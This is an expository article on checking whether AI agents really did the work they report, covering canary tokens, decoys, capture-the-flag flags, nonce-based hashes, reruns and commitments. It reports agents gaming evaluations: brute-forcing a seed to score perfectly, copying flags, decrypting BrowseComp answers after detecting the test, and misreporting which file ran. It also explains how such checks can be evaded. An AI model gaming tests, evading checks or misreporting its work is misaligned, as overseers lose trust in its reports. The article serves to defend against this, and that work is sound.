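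Two pieces of evidence can be stronger than one, but only if they fail independently. If the test count and the token were independent, their ratios would multiply to 1,000. But an agent that finds the token in an old log will probably find the count there too, so the count adds almost no further evidence.

Whether odds of 117 to 1 are high enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Thompson and colleagues quote law professor Richard Friedman's rule that a court should convict only if the odds of guilt are at least the harm of a false conviction divided by the harm of a false acquittal. The developer might ship a broken release after wrongly accepting the report, but would only have to rerun the tests after wrongly rejecting it. If a broken release would be 200 times as bad as rerunning the tests, 117 to 1 is too low, and the developer should rerun the tests.

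### Four requirements

The correct value should be unlikely to appear if the agent did not take the action. The value therefore has to be unpredictable, newly generated, tied to that particular action, and unavailable to the agent until the action is done.

A long, random value can still be predictable to a model that has seen it. BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of language model tests, includes a unique hexadecimal string in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a LessWrong forum post, models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string. It is too long to guess, but it is public and models have memorised it, so its appearance in an agent's output is not evidence that the agent opened a BIG-bench file. A verifier needs a new value that has never been published.

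Freshness rules out replaying an old result. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common way to establish it. But a nonce in a signed message shows only that the signature is recent. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Internet Engineering Task Force, 2023) makes this point in its framework for signed statements about a device's state. A device may save measurements when it starts up and sign them much later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. In the same way, a tool could sign today's nonce together with yesterday's result, "412 passed".

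In one remedy from the IETF document, the signer states how old the result was when it signed. The verifier adds that age to the time since it sent the nonce and compares the total with a limit. For example, a result that was a day old at signing fails a ten-minute limit even if the nonce went out five seconds ago. This works only if the verifier trusts the signer to state the age correctly. Otherwise, the nonce has to go into the test run before the first test starts.

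Even fresh evidence may belong to a different action. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A random token from one of those runs, even if only minutes old, would have been evidence about a different file. The evidence has to include something that identifies the exact version, such as the file's hash.

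Binding also depends on what releases the token. If the last line of a test script prints it, an agent can delete the tests, keep that line, and still get the token, so the token proves only that the last line ran.

The remaining requirement is that the agent can't get the value by copying it. If a flag sits in plain text inside a program, an agent can find it without any attack by running a standard command that lists the program's readable strings. Agents can also copy flags from the internet. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, with several of its flags coming from published solutions. In some of the entries that *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) examined, a plausible solving script ended by printing a hard-coded flag, and the judges couldn't tell whether the flag came from the documented work or from a public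 write-up.

Basu's receipts avoid this because the harness creates a receipt only after it has run the tool, so there is no valid receipt to copy before the call. The harness then gives the model the output and the receipt's identifier.

### When the value is missing

If the token does not appear, the developer needs a different ratio:

P(no E given A) / P(no E given not A).

The numerator of this fraction is the share of real test runs that lose the token. A run can lose it because the harness cuts the output before the last line, a summary of the earlier conversation drops it, or the model doesn't repeat it. *False positives in DNA identification 5*, a post on the statistics blog *Probably?*, works through the equivalent case of a DNA test that reports no match, where the chance of a missed match limits how far the result can clear a suspect.

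Keeping the prior of 0.7 and the 2% chance of copying, the results are as follows.

| Real runs that lose the token | Probability that the tests ran if the token appears | Probability if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.992 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.991 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.988 | 0.42 |

If 30% of real test runs lose the token, a token that does appear is only slightly weaker evidence that the agent ran the tests, because an agent that skipped them would still rarely have it. A missing token becomes much weaker evidence that the agent skipped the tests, since many honest runs would also lack it. At a 10% loss rate, a token that appears multiplies the odds that the agent ran the tests by 45, while a missing one divides those odds by only about 10.

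Careful design can make copying of tokens very rare, but how often tokens are lost depends on every step between the tool and the verifier. A verifier can avoid many of these losses by reading the token from the tool's full output instead of relying on the model to repeat it. If the token is still missing, the developer should check whether the output was cut before concluding that the agent made up the run.

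## Canary values planted in files, tool outputs and targets

Reading a file leaves almost no trace, so a verifier who wants evidence of it has to set up a way to get it beforehand. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review 60 configuration files, and the agent replies that it has read them all. The developer could have tested that claim with a canary value. Before the run, a script generates a random value, puts it where the agent can reach it only by taking the required action, and keeps a copy where the agent can't look. Afterwards, the developer checks whether the value turned up.

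### Planting a value, step by step

The value should come from the operating system's random number generator, and every run needs a new one. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents use what they learned in earlier sessions, requires this. Its harness injects the secret values, and its validator rejects a test if a person or a language model made up the decisive secret.

Agents have exploited a random number generator whose starting value, or seed, they could guess. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to write a strategy for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that reproduced the first round, then used it to work out the hidden payoffs. Its score rose from about 0.4, which a genuine strategy would earn, to a perfect 1.0.

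A developer can generate a separate token for each of 60 files from a single secret key. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) computes a message authentication code from each file's identifier and keeps the first 128 bits as that file's token, which is long enough that accidental matches are not a concern. If the developer adds a run number to the identifier, every run gets its own set of tokens.

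A test also needs somewhere to hide the expected value. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) describes 200 capture-the-flag challenges, each with its correct flag stored in the same file as its name and description. The software shows the model the description but not the flag. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which an agent tries to extract a flag from another model. The test software removes the flag from every response, so the attacking agent learns only whether it succeeded and can't pass the flag on to a later run. But the flag is stored in a directory protected by a README instruction to stay out. An agent could ignore that instruction, so a researcher reviewed the transcripts of every session to confirm that no capture had used the directory.

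The last step is the comparison. To check whether the model read something, the developer should search for the token in the messages that the harness sent to the model. The tool's full output may contain text that the model never received. If the harness cut a long file down to a preview, for example, a token in the missing part never reached the model. For the 412 tests, the developer did best to take the token from the full output, because the question was whether the tests had run.

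Short or ordinary values also turn up by coincidence. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers gave each visitor to their websites a slightly different page, then looked for those differences in chatbots' answers to learn which visitors were collecting text for which chatbot. Some of the tokens were dates and numbers, so a chatbot that gave its knowledge cutoff as 2024 matched a visitor whose page contained "2024". The researchers had to discard such matches.

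### Stack canaries, honeytokens and ringers

Canary values are named after the "canary word" in *StackGuard*, a 1998 defence by Cowan, Pu and colleagues against a common attack on C programs. The canary word was named after the birds that miners took underground. While a function runs, its data sits in memory close to its return address, which tells the program where to continue afterwards. An attacker who sends more data than the function has room for can overwrite that address and take control of the program. *StackGuard* puts the canary word between the data and the address, and the function checks the word before returning. The attack writes to memory in sequence, so it can't easily reach the address without damaging the canary.

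An attacker can get around StackGuard's canary by finding a rare flaw that skips over it or by writing the correct value back in place. A constant canary makes the second method easy, so StackGuard chose random words each time a program started. However, Newsham (1997) complained on a security mailing list that the early version's random value was easy to guess. StackGuard raises an alarm when the value is damaged, while a verifier checking an agent looks for an intact value, but both rely on the value being impossible to bypass.

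In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on another mailing list that defenders plant information that should never move across a network. He named these decoys "honeytokens", after honeypots, the decoy computers that defenders set up for intruders to attack. Spitzner (2003), in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, replied the same day with a design for a fake payroll document containing a unique tracking number that monitoring software could search for. A few months later, Symantec's *Honeytokens* (2003) gave the example of a hospital that adds a medical record for a "John F. Kennedy" to its database. No such patient exists, so nobody has a reason to open the record. The article also suggested planting a different fake password in each executive's email, so that a login attempt with one of them would reveal whose mailbox the intruder had read. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea from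 honeytokens to honeywords, which are decoy entries in a password database, and to Canarytokens, an online service that generates decoys.

The use of planted values to check claims of coverage has a different origin. In 2001, Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov considered a supervisor who pays strangers to search for the input that produces a given output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Each participant is supposed to try every input in an assigned range. Most ranges don't contain the answer, so a lazy participant can skip the work and report finding nothing. Golle and Mironov proposed that the supervisor secretly pick a few inputs from each range, compute their outputs, and add those outputs to the list of targets. An honest participant will find all of these "ringers", while one who searches 80% of the range has an 80% chance of finding each.

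The developer should keep the number of tokens secret, because an agent that knows it can stop after finding the last one, just as a participant who knows the number of ringers can. If the agent knows that the folder contains five tokens and opens files in random order until it has them all, it will stop after about 51 of the 60 files on average.

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) applied the idea to online storage. A customer encrypts a file, hides random "sentinel" blocks in it, and later asks the storage company for some of them. If the company has damaged a fifth of the file, each requested sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of exposing the damage, so requesting a few hundred makes detection nearly certain. But each request reveals where a sentinel is, which limits how many checks the customer can make. *StealthGuard* (Azraoui, Elkhiyaoui and colleagues) later disguised the requests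 so that the company can't tell which block the customer is checking.

### How many tokens a folder needs

In the developer's folder, suppose the agent read 48 of the 60 files and claimed to have read them all. The developer had put tokens in t files, chosen at random. The chance that every token happens to be in a file the agent read is

P = (48/60) × (47/59) × … × ((48 − t + 1)/(60 − t + 1)).

With five tokens, this probability is 48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 × 45/57 × 44/56, or about 31%. With ten it is about 9%, and at 18 it first falls below 1%, to 0.8%. Finding all five would therefore favour a complete review over this partial one by a likelihood ratio of only about 3, compared with about 127 for finding all 18.

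The number of tokens needed depends heavily on how much the agent skipped.

| Files skipped, of 60 | All 5 tokens found by luck | All 10 found by luck | Tokens needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 83% | 60 |
| 3 | 77% | 57% | 47 |
| 12 | 31% | 9% | 18 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.04% | 7 |

A handful of tokens will expose an agent that skipped half the folder, but usually not one that skipped a single file. To test the claim "I read all 60", the developer needs a token in every file. A script can add 60 tokens as easily as five, but each token changes a file, which may break a program or invalidate a signature, and gives the agent another chance to notice the check.

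A missing token is stronger evidence because, if the harness recorded everything it sent to the model, it shows that the agent did not see the whole file. One missing token is therefore enough to refute a claim to have read every file in full.

### Tokens found without reading

The calculation assumes that the agent's choice of files is unrelated to where the tokens are, but a single text search can break that assumption. If every token consists of 32 hexadecimal digits, a search for long hexadecimal strings prints them all, and an agent can get a perfect score without opening any files. P is then 1 however many tokens there are, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1 as well. An agent that runs such a search need not be cheating, because searching for long random strings is a standard way to look for leaked passwords and keys in a security review.

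Juels and Kaliski avoided this by encrypting the file, which made sentinels look like every other block. A developer can't encrypt files the agent has to read, but can make the tokens look like ordinary content. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a similar method for a different purpose, identifying the account behind an unknown agent. A website owner plants values in what the agent reads, and the company that serves the model searches its logs for them. The simplest version inserts a random identifier. In the other, a language model writes a large pool of plausible details that the agent has to take into account to do its task, and the website owner draws some of them at random. Because the randomness comes from the draw, it matters less that the model is poor at producing random values. Such details are much easier to guess than a 128-bit token. One drawn from a pool of 1,000 provides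 only about 10 bits, though combining details from several files can make up for that.

In the configuration folder, the detail could be an odd timeout setting in each file. It is safer for the developer to search the transcript for these settings, up to the agent's closing message, than to ask for them afterwards, because the agent could look them up then.

A verifier who has a trustworthy transcript may not need to plant values. The unique lines that Smyth and colleagues looked for in OverclaimBench served the same purpose. A model might have guessed some of them, but a guess in its own prose wouldn't have counted. Such lines also have no common pattern to search for. Planted random values are most useful to a verifier who sees only the agent's report, or who has a transcript but doesn't know whether to trust it.

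Finding a token is also weak evidence that the agent read the text around it. An agent that reads only the first ten lines of each file will find every token placed at the top. Random positions make this less likely. If the agent reads the first half of every file, ten tokens placed at random in ten files will all fall in the part it read only about 0.1% of the time. Smyth and colleagues used a stricter test for their planted defects, counting a defect as read only if every line needed to recognise it had reached the model. Even this test shows only that the model received the text. Whether the model took the text into account is a matter of review quality, which planted defects measure better than any token could.

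Nobody appears to have measured how often planted tokens catch agents that falsely claim to have read something. The scraper study and *Who Owns This Agent?* plant values to find out who is reading, while *DreamBench-SWE* uses them to test memory. How often agents miss tokens in files they did read, or find tokens in files they didn't, is therefore largely unknown, and a developer would have to estimate both rates in trial runs. *DreamBench-SWE* includes a simple version of such a trial, accepting a test only if a baseline run fails it and a reference solution passes.

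### Flags as proof of reaching a target

Capture-the-flag contests have used flags as proof of a break-in since 1993, when the DEF CON security conference held the first contest. Flags have more evidence behind them than any other planted value. Checking a flag takes one comparison, and Shao and colleagues list this as one of the main advantages of using such challenges to test language models.

Milner and colleagues traced 1,056 recovered flags and found neither a recorded attack nor a confirmed chain of reasoning behind 16.2% of them. The share ranged from 8.6% on the CTFTiny benchmark to 31.0% on Cybench.

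Most of the unsupported flags came from poor placement. In 151 cases the agent could read the flag without attacking anything, while in only 17 did it recall the flag or look it up. In one of the lookups, an agent that couldn't connect to its target found the flag in a write-up in the contest organisers' public code repository.

Copying becomes far more common when agents can search the web freely. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an agent a search tool and had it begin each NYU CTF Bench challenge with a search, as human contestants often do. This was the experiment in which the score nearly doubled. The logs contained 71 instances of what the researchers call cheating. The agent copied the flag from an outside source in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other eight. Once, the agent installed the benchmark's public software package, which held every flag, so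 hiding the answer from the model in the harness did not help.

A new flag for each run would have made those 63 copies useless, but the agent could still have followed a published solution. It would then have carried out the attack, so the new flag would correctly show that it reached the target, but not that it could have found the attack by itself. A company that hires an agent to test its defences mostly wants to know whether the agent got in, while a researcher measuring skill needs challenges with no published solution.

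Lee and colleagues therefore ran agents in live contests, whose challenges are new. The agents solved 6.3% of those challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, though some of that gap could come from differences in difficulty. In a separate comparison on the old challenges, telling the agent not to use prior knowledge of them reduced its success rate from 13.6% to 9.7%, which also suggests some reliance on known solutions. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

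*Reveree* (2026) measured recall by giving models only the challenge descriptions and asking for the flags. Claude Opus 4.7 produced exact flags for 7.4% of the challenges in picoCTF, a widely used training set. A correct picoCTF flag from that model therefore has an average likelihood ratio of at most 13.5. No model produced an exact flag from NYU CTF Bench.

The same check works outside security. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce numerical results from astrophysics papers, so each published number acts as a kind of flag. When the researchers removed the tools for running code and told the models to guess, under 9% of the answers were right. The benchmark masks the key numbers in the papers it gives to agents. When the numbers were left in, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them despite instructions not to.

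Unsupported flags also affect comparisons between models. When Milner and colleagues counted only the flags that followed a recorded attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking changed considerably (a rank correlation of 0.60 with the original). Removing bad challenges would only partly fix this, because 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved had both supported and unsupported recoveries. For those challenges, the quality of the flag as evidence varied between runs.

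### Decoys that raise an alarm

A decoy tests a claim such as "I did not do W". The verifier plants something the agent would touch only by doing W, such as a password that opens nothing or a marker file the agent has no reason to change, and sets an alarm on it. If the alarm goes off, the claim is probably false. If it doesn't, the evidence for the claim is stronger the more likely W was to set off the alarm.

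Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models attacking a mock database service. In the first experiment, a debugging page on the service revealed a working key, and several decoys were planted elsewhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the protected records. A defender relying on the decoys' alarms would have missed the attack.

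Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the real key had been and ran 60 sessions under three conditions.

| What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the alarm led to a block |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An error, because the page was gone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A decoy key with an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak was enough to stop the theft, and the decoy showed who had attempted it. The decoy detected 19 of 20 attempts, so an untriggered decoy would reduce the odds that an attempt had occurred by a factor of about 20. That figure is rough because, with only 20 sessions, the true share of missed attempts could exceed 20%, which would bring the factor below 5. It also applies only to this route, since an agent that stole the records some other way would never touch the decoy.

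Alarms can also be false. In a later experiment, Ghifiardi gave a legitimate agent the correct key in its instructions. The agent opened the debugging page anyway, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. Symantec's 2003 article warned that someone who opens a decoy may only be a confused employee. Language models may make this mistake more often, because they tend to use whatever looks helpful. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments. All the results come from one artificial service and two models with under ten billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

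Decoys cause fewer false alarms when the agent doesn't need them for honest work. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the model's context contains only decoys. The agent can do its job without ever writing a credential, so a decoy in its answer indicates a leak. A simple text search would miss a decoy that the model had encoded or spread over several replies. The design also doesn't cover credentials that the model puts into a tool call, where an agent would normally use them.

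*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) uses decoys to study mistakes instead of misconduct. It adds fake tools to an agent's list, each with a flaw that a careful reader would notice, such as an out-of-date version or a required key that the agent can't have. A call to a fake tool shows that the agent chose badly. The 72 fake tools are fixed and public, so future models could learn to avoid them without getting better at choosing tools.

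### Values that give the test away

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can identify honeypots and avoid them. It also describes newer systems that add fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far. An agent's ability to recognise decoys mainly weakens the absence of an alarm as evidence that it didn't do W, because it can do W without setting off an alarm. Agents with this ability may be the ones the verifier is most worried about.

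Tokens meant to prove reading can have a similar effect. An agent that sees a line labelled "canary" followed by random digits can infer that somebody is checking whether it read the file. In everyday use this may help, since an agent that expects a check may read more carefully. In an evaluation it spoils the measurement, because the agent may behave differently without an obvious check. Tokens used in evaluations should therefore look like the text around them.

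In one documented case, a published canary string helped a model get the answers to a test. BrowseComp is a set of difficult questions that agents answer by searching the web. Its makers encrypted the answers to keep them out of search results. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes a run in which the model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found its source code online. The canary string that marked the benchmark's files was also the decryption key for the answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model decrypted all 1,266 answers.

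The effect on the overall score was small. After improving its search for answers obtained in unintended ways, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent result from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, the search flagged 11 more questions. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still got eight right. The agents could evidently have found most of the 11 answers by legitimate research, but their correct answers in the first run didn't show that they had.

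### Canary strings in benchmark files

The canary string in BrowseComp is the same kind as BIG-bench's and has only the name in common with per-run canary values. Such a string must be public and stay the same for years because developers need to know it to filter training data for it.

If a model can recite a benchmark's canary string, it has probably trained on text containing that string, possibly including the benchmark's questions. Failure to recite it proves little, because the model may have seen the files without memorising the string, or trained on copies with the string removed.

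*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether agents discriminate, uses one string to detect two kinds of leak. The string appears in the project's public code repository and next to every question in an unpublished set. A model that reproduces the string may have learned it from the public repository. But if the model's developers never had access to that repository, the unpublished questions have probably leaked. The check also accepts near matches, because a model may reproduce a memorised string with a character missing or changed.

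A per-run token can end up in training data too if someone publishes the transcript. That does no harm as long as the developer never uses the token again.

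## Hashes and repeated computations

A developer has to plant a canary value before the run starts, but can ask the agent for a file's hash at any time. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, too many to guess.

### What a matching hash shows

If an agent reports the correct hash of a file, whoever computed that hash had the file's exact bytes. Someone other than the agent may have computed it, and the hash doesn't show when it was computed.

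An agent can often copy a file's hash without opening the file. Software projects publish hashes next to downloads so that users can check for damage, and package managers save them in lock files. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, stores a hash of every file it tracks, and a single command lists them all.

Even a hash that the agent computed itself is poor evidence that it read the file. In the folder of 60 configuration files, one command would hash all of them, and the model would receive 60 hashes but none of the settings. Compiling a module, as GPT-5.6-terra did with unread modules on OverclaimBench, is poor evidence of reading for the same reason.

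A hash is more useful when the verifier computes it. *RedCode* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents carry out risky instructions, includes a task in which the agent must write certain content to a file. The evaluation script then computes the file's MD5 hash and compares it with a value calculated in advance. A match shows that the file has the expected content, whatever the agent says about it.

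Since 2004, researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. This doesn't matter in *RedCode*, where the evaluators chose the expected content themselves. But if the agent supplied the file, it could prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash. SHA-256 is the usual replacement for MD5.

### Adding a nonce

A verifier can make copied hashes useless by asking for the hash of a nonce and the file together:

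response = SHA-256(nonce + file),

where the plus sign means putting one directly after the other. Suppose the developer's test run wrote 25,000 bytes of output to a file called results.txt, and the harness saved a copy where the agent can't reach it. The next day, the developer wants to know whether the agent's workspace still has the same file.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, such as 7c1e90b4, and sends it to the agent. In practice it should be longer, so that nobody can prepare answers for every possible nonce.
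2. The agent puts the nonce in front of the contents of results.txt and hashes the result.
3. The verifier does the same with its own copy and compares the two hashes.

An agent that has only the ordinary hash of results.txt can't answer, because it has no practical way to compute the new hash from that one.

The nonce has to come before the file. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and keeps only a 32-byte internal state after each one. If the nonce came last, an agent could process the file once, save the state and any leftover bytes, delete the file, and still answer every later challenge by continuing from the saved state. With the nonce first, the state differs for each challenge from the first block on.

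To check the response, the verifier must also have the file, or have had it at some point. It could compute the answers to 100 nonces in advance, keep only the nonces and answers, and use each pair once. Asking the agent to send the file doesn't help a verifier that never had it, since an agent that had invented results.txt could hash its invention correctly.

The challenge therefore can't establish that the tests ran, and a developer with a trusted copy of the output can read the total there. It suits narrower questions, such as whether an agent downloaded the right dataset or has the current version of a document. Even then, the agent might forward the nonce to another machine that has the file, and a correct response is no better evidence than an ordinary hash that the agent read the file.

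### Hashes from memory

Developers can also use a hash to test whether a sandbox, an isolated environment for an agent's code, executes that code. The verifier gives the agent a string and asks it to run a program that prints the string's MD5 hash. Unlike in the file challenge, the model already has the whole input, so a correct hash is evidence of execution only if the model couldn't have produced it without running code.

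An agent may be able to reproduce the hash of a common string without computing it. The MD5 hash of "hello", 5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592, appears in many tutorials, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which begins e3b0c442. If an agent reports the empty-file hash for its test output, the file was probably empty or the agent repeated the hash from memory.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes hashes in a benchmark of when agents need tools. The easy hash questions use MD5 or SHA-1 on well-known strings, the medium ones use less familiar phrases, and the hard ones use five hash functions that the researchers modified with unusual constants. Across 18 kinds of task, including hashing, arithmetic and scheduling, six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families averaged 69.4% on easy questions, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones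 without tools. These averages don't show how often the models got a hash right. The hard hash questions also don't give the modified constants, so a wrong answer shows that the model didn't know the function, but not whether it could have computed it.

Models can recall much more obscure values than the hash of "hello". In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), language models set each other puzzles. One model writes a short program, and the other has to find an input that makes it return "true". In one round, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked a number against the first Bitcoin block, without mentioning Bitcoin. People who create Bitcoin blocks search for a number, called a nonce, that gives the block's data a hash below a set limit. Finding this block's nonce by trial could have taken up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) attempts, but Claude Opus 4.7 recalled it and answered 2083236893.

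The program correctly accepted the answer because the number was right, but the answer wasn't proof of a long search. In another round, GPT-5.5 hid a password behind a function that repeats its hashing step 4,096 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved it by recognising a published test value from an internet standard. Slowing a function down doesn't help if its output for that input is already public.

An agent can also recall a value slightly wrong. GPT-5.5 lost a round because it reproduced a 64-digit cryptographic constant with one incorrect digit. A verifier should reject a hash with one wrong digit, but the agent almost certainly had the right hash and miscopied or misremembered it, because a different file would have produced a completely different hash.

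### Hashes worked out in text

A new random string rules out recall, but a model might still compute its hash step by step. MD5 splits a message into blocks of 64 bytes. For each block, it updates four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, over 64 rounds. In round i it computes

new b = b + rotate(a + f + K + M, s),

where f is a mixture of b, c and d, K is a constant for that round, M is a piece of the message, and "rotate" shifts the bits in a circle by s places. The additions discard anything beyond 32 bits. The four numbers then change places, and the next round starts from the result, so one wrong bit early on ruins the hash.

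Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested whether gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, could carry out this procedure on short strings it was unlikely to have memorised. In the main experiment, ordinary code did the arithmetic. The model had to make 196 calls to seven tools in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next. If every step depends on the one before, a per-step accuracy of p gives a success rate of about p^196, so 99% accuracy would produce a correct hash only 14% of the time.

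The model did better than that when it finished. On one provider's servers, 34 runs produced a hash and 21 of those hashes were correct (62%), which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs there produced no hash, because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. For a verifier, the 21 successes matter more than the difference between these rates. An agent trying to deceive the verifier with a hash could start again after a run that produced none, though it couldn't tell a wrong hash from a right one without checking.

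Pai and Xian then replaced the arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model, which worked out each operation three times. Software passed messages between the copies and returned the majority answer to the first. Pai and Xian report that the pair could compute an MD5 hash without using code for exact arithmetic. This differs from one model writing out a hash in a single reply, but gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025 and uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. A verifier should assume that the strongest current models can work out the MD5 hash of a short string in text, given enough time.

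The model's success rate fell sharply when Pai and Xian removed its written reasoning from the context between turns. Moving the same text into the model's visible messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 steps.

There are also limits on what a model can compute without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculates upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. Such a bound can show that a model couldn't compute a function without readable intermediate steps because the function needs a longer chain of steps than the bound allows. It doesn't show that the model can compute a function that needs a shorter chain. A verifier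 can make the required chain as long as they want by asking for a hash to be hashed repeatedly.

| What the verifier asks for | Could the model recall it? | Rounds to work out in text |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 of "hello" | Yes | 64 |
| MD5 of a new 16-character random string | No | 64 |
| SHA-256 of a new nonce and a 25,000-byte file | No | About 25,000 |
| SHA-256 applied 100,000 times, starting from a new nonce | No | 6.4 million |

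SHA-256 also has 64 rounds per block, but it updates eight numbers instead of four, so each round offers more chances for error. Longer files are much harder to hash correctly at the error rate Pai and Xian measured. If a model got each block right 62% of the time, it would get all ten blocks of a 600-byte file right less than 1% of the time. A much more accurate model, at 99.9% per block, would get all 391 blocks of the 25,000-byte example right about two times in three.

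Even at only 100 tokens per round, such a model would have to write 2.5 million tokens to process those blocks, while a computer hashes the file in less than a millisecond. The safest test of a sandbox therefore uses a new random string, many repetitions and a deadline of a few seconds. A correct answer within the deadline then shows that a computer did the hashing, but not which computer, since the agent may have had access to a second machine.

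### Running the computation again

A verifier can also ignore the agent's evidence and repeat the work. For the 412 tests, the developer would run the original tests on the agent's code on a clean machine. If all 412 pass, the agent's claim about the result is very likely true. The rerun is no evidence that the agent ran the tests, because it could have guessed the result correctly. But most developers care more about whether the code works than about who tested it.

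A rerun is risky because the verifier executes code written by the party it is checking. That code could print a fake success message or end the test program early with an exit code of zero. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a verifier designed to resist this. The expected answers and the seeds for generating test inputs stay outside the agent's workspace. The submitted code runs in a sandbox where it can't create files, start other programs or open network connections.

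Before each experiment, the researchers attacked their own verifier with forged success messages, early exits, constant answers, and answers copied from the examples the agent could see. The experiment could go ahead only if the verifier rejected all of them.

That verifier also runs the code on inputs the agent has never seen, which a plain rerun of known tests doesn't do. New inputs are good for catching hard-coded answers, but they can easily miss a rare bug. For one kind of task, the verifier compares the agent's library with independent implementations on 32 random graphs (networks of points and links). If the library gave wrong answers for one graph in ten, it would have about a 3% chance of passing all 32. If it failed on one in a hundred, the chance would be about 72%.

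Some actions can't be repeated safely. For example, rerunning a command that sends an email sends a second email. Repeating a computation usually takes as long as running it the first time, which is fine for a three-minute test suite but not for a three-week simulation. The Bitcoin puzzle is one exception, because finding a valid number can take billions of attempts but checking it takes only one. Cryptographic proofs are designed to make other computations similarly easy to check.

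### Repeating a random sample

The verifier can use less computation by repeating only part of the work. For example, if an agent reports the results of 1,000 separate simulations, the verifier can rerun a random sample of them. The arithmetic is the same as for canary values in a folder.

| Results the agent made up, of 1,000 | Reruns for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 43 |
| 10 | 368 |
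| 1 | 990 |

*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) distinguishes between lazy execution, which skips or approximates steps to save effort, and adversarial execution, which manipulates the computation for some advantage. Random sampling works well against lazy execution because an agent saves little by skipping ten simulations out of a thousand. But an adversarial agent may need to change only one result, such as the one that decides whether a product is safe. The verifier should therefore always rerun such critical results and rerun a random sample of the rest.

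### Honest results that don't match

Two genuine runs of the same program can produce different output. Test programs usually print how long they took, so one run might end with "412 passed in 38.21s" and the next with "412 passed in 37.94s". The hashes of the two outputs won't match, although the test results are the same. The developer can avoid this by comparing only the number of passes and failures, or by removing times and dates before hashing.

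Random numbers cause a similar problem, which developers can often solve by fixing the seed. Sun and colleagues did this for their benchmark, so rerunning any of their task generators gives the same bytes. But a fixed seed can also make a test easier to cheat on if the agent learns the seed.

The result of decimal arithmetic on a computer can depend on the order of operations. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that splits a sum across several processors may add the parts in a different order each time. Language models have this problem too. Their temperature setting controls how randomly they choose words, and a setting of zero should make them always choose the most likely one. But Pai and Xian warn that the compressed models they used don't always give identical output at zero.

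For such results, the verifier has to accept small differences. A tolerance of 0.1% prevents most false alarms but also lets an agent shift every result by 0.1%. The verifier can choose the tolerance by running the honest computation several times and measuring how much the results vary.

Tests that fail at random need similar care. If one of the 412 tests fails in one run out of 20, a single rerun has a 5% chance of contradicting an honest report that it passed. Several reruns would show that the test is unreliable, but not whether it passed when the agent ran it.

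### Committing to a result

Random sampling works only if the agent fixes its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. An agent that knew the 43 chosen simulations in advance could run only those and invent the other 957. To fix its answers, the agent could send all 1,000 results first, but they may be too large or confidential. It can instead send a hash of the results file, which serves as a commitment. The verifier then draws the sample, the agent reveals the results, and the verifier checks that they match the hash before rerunning anything. If the agent changes even one result after learning the sample, the hash no longer matches.

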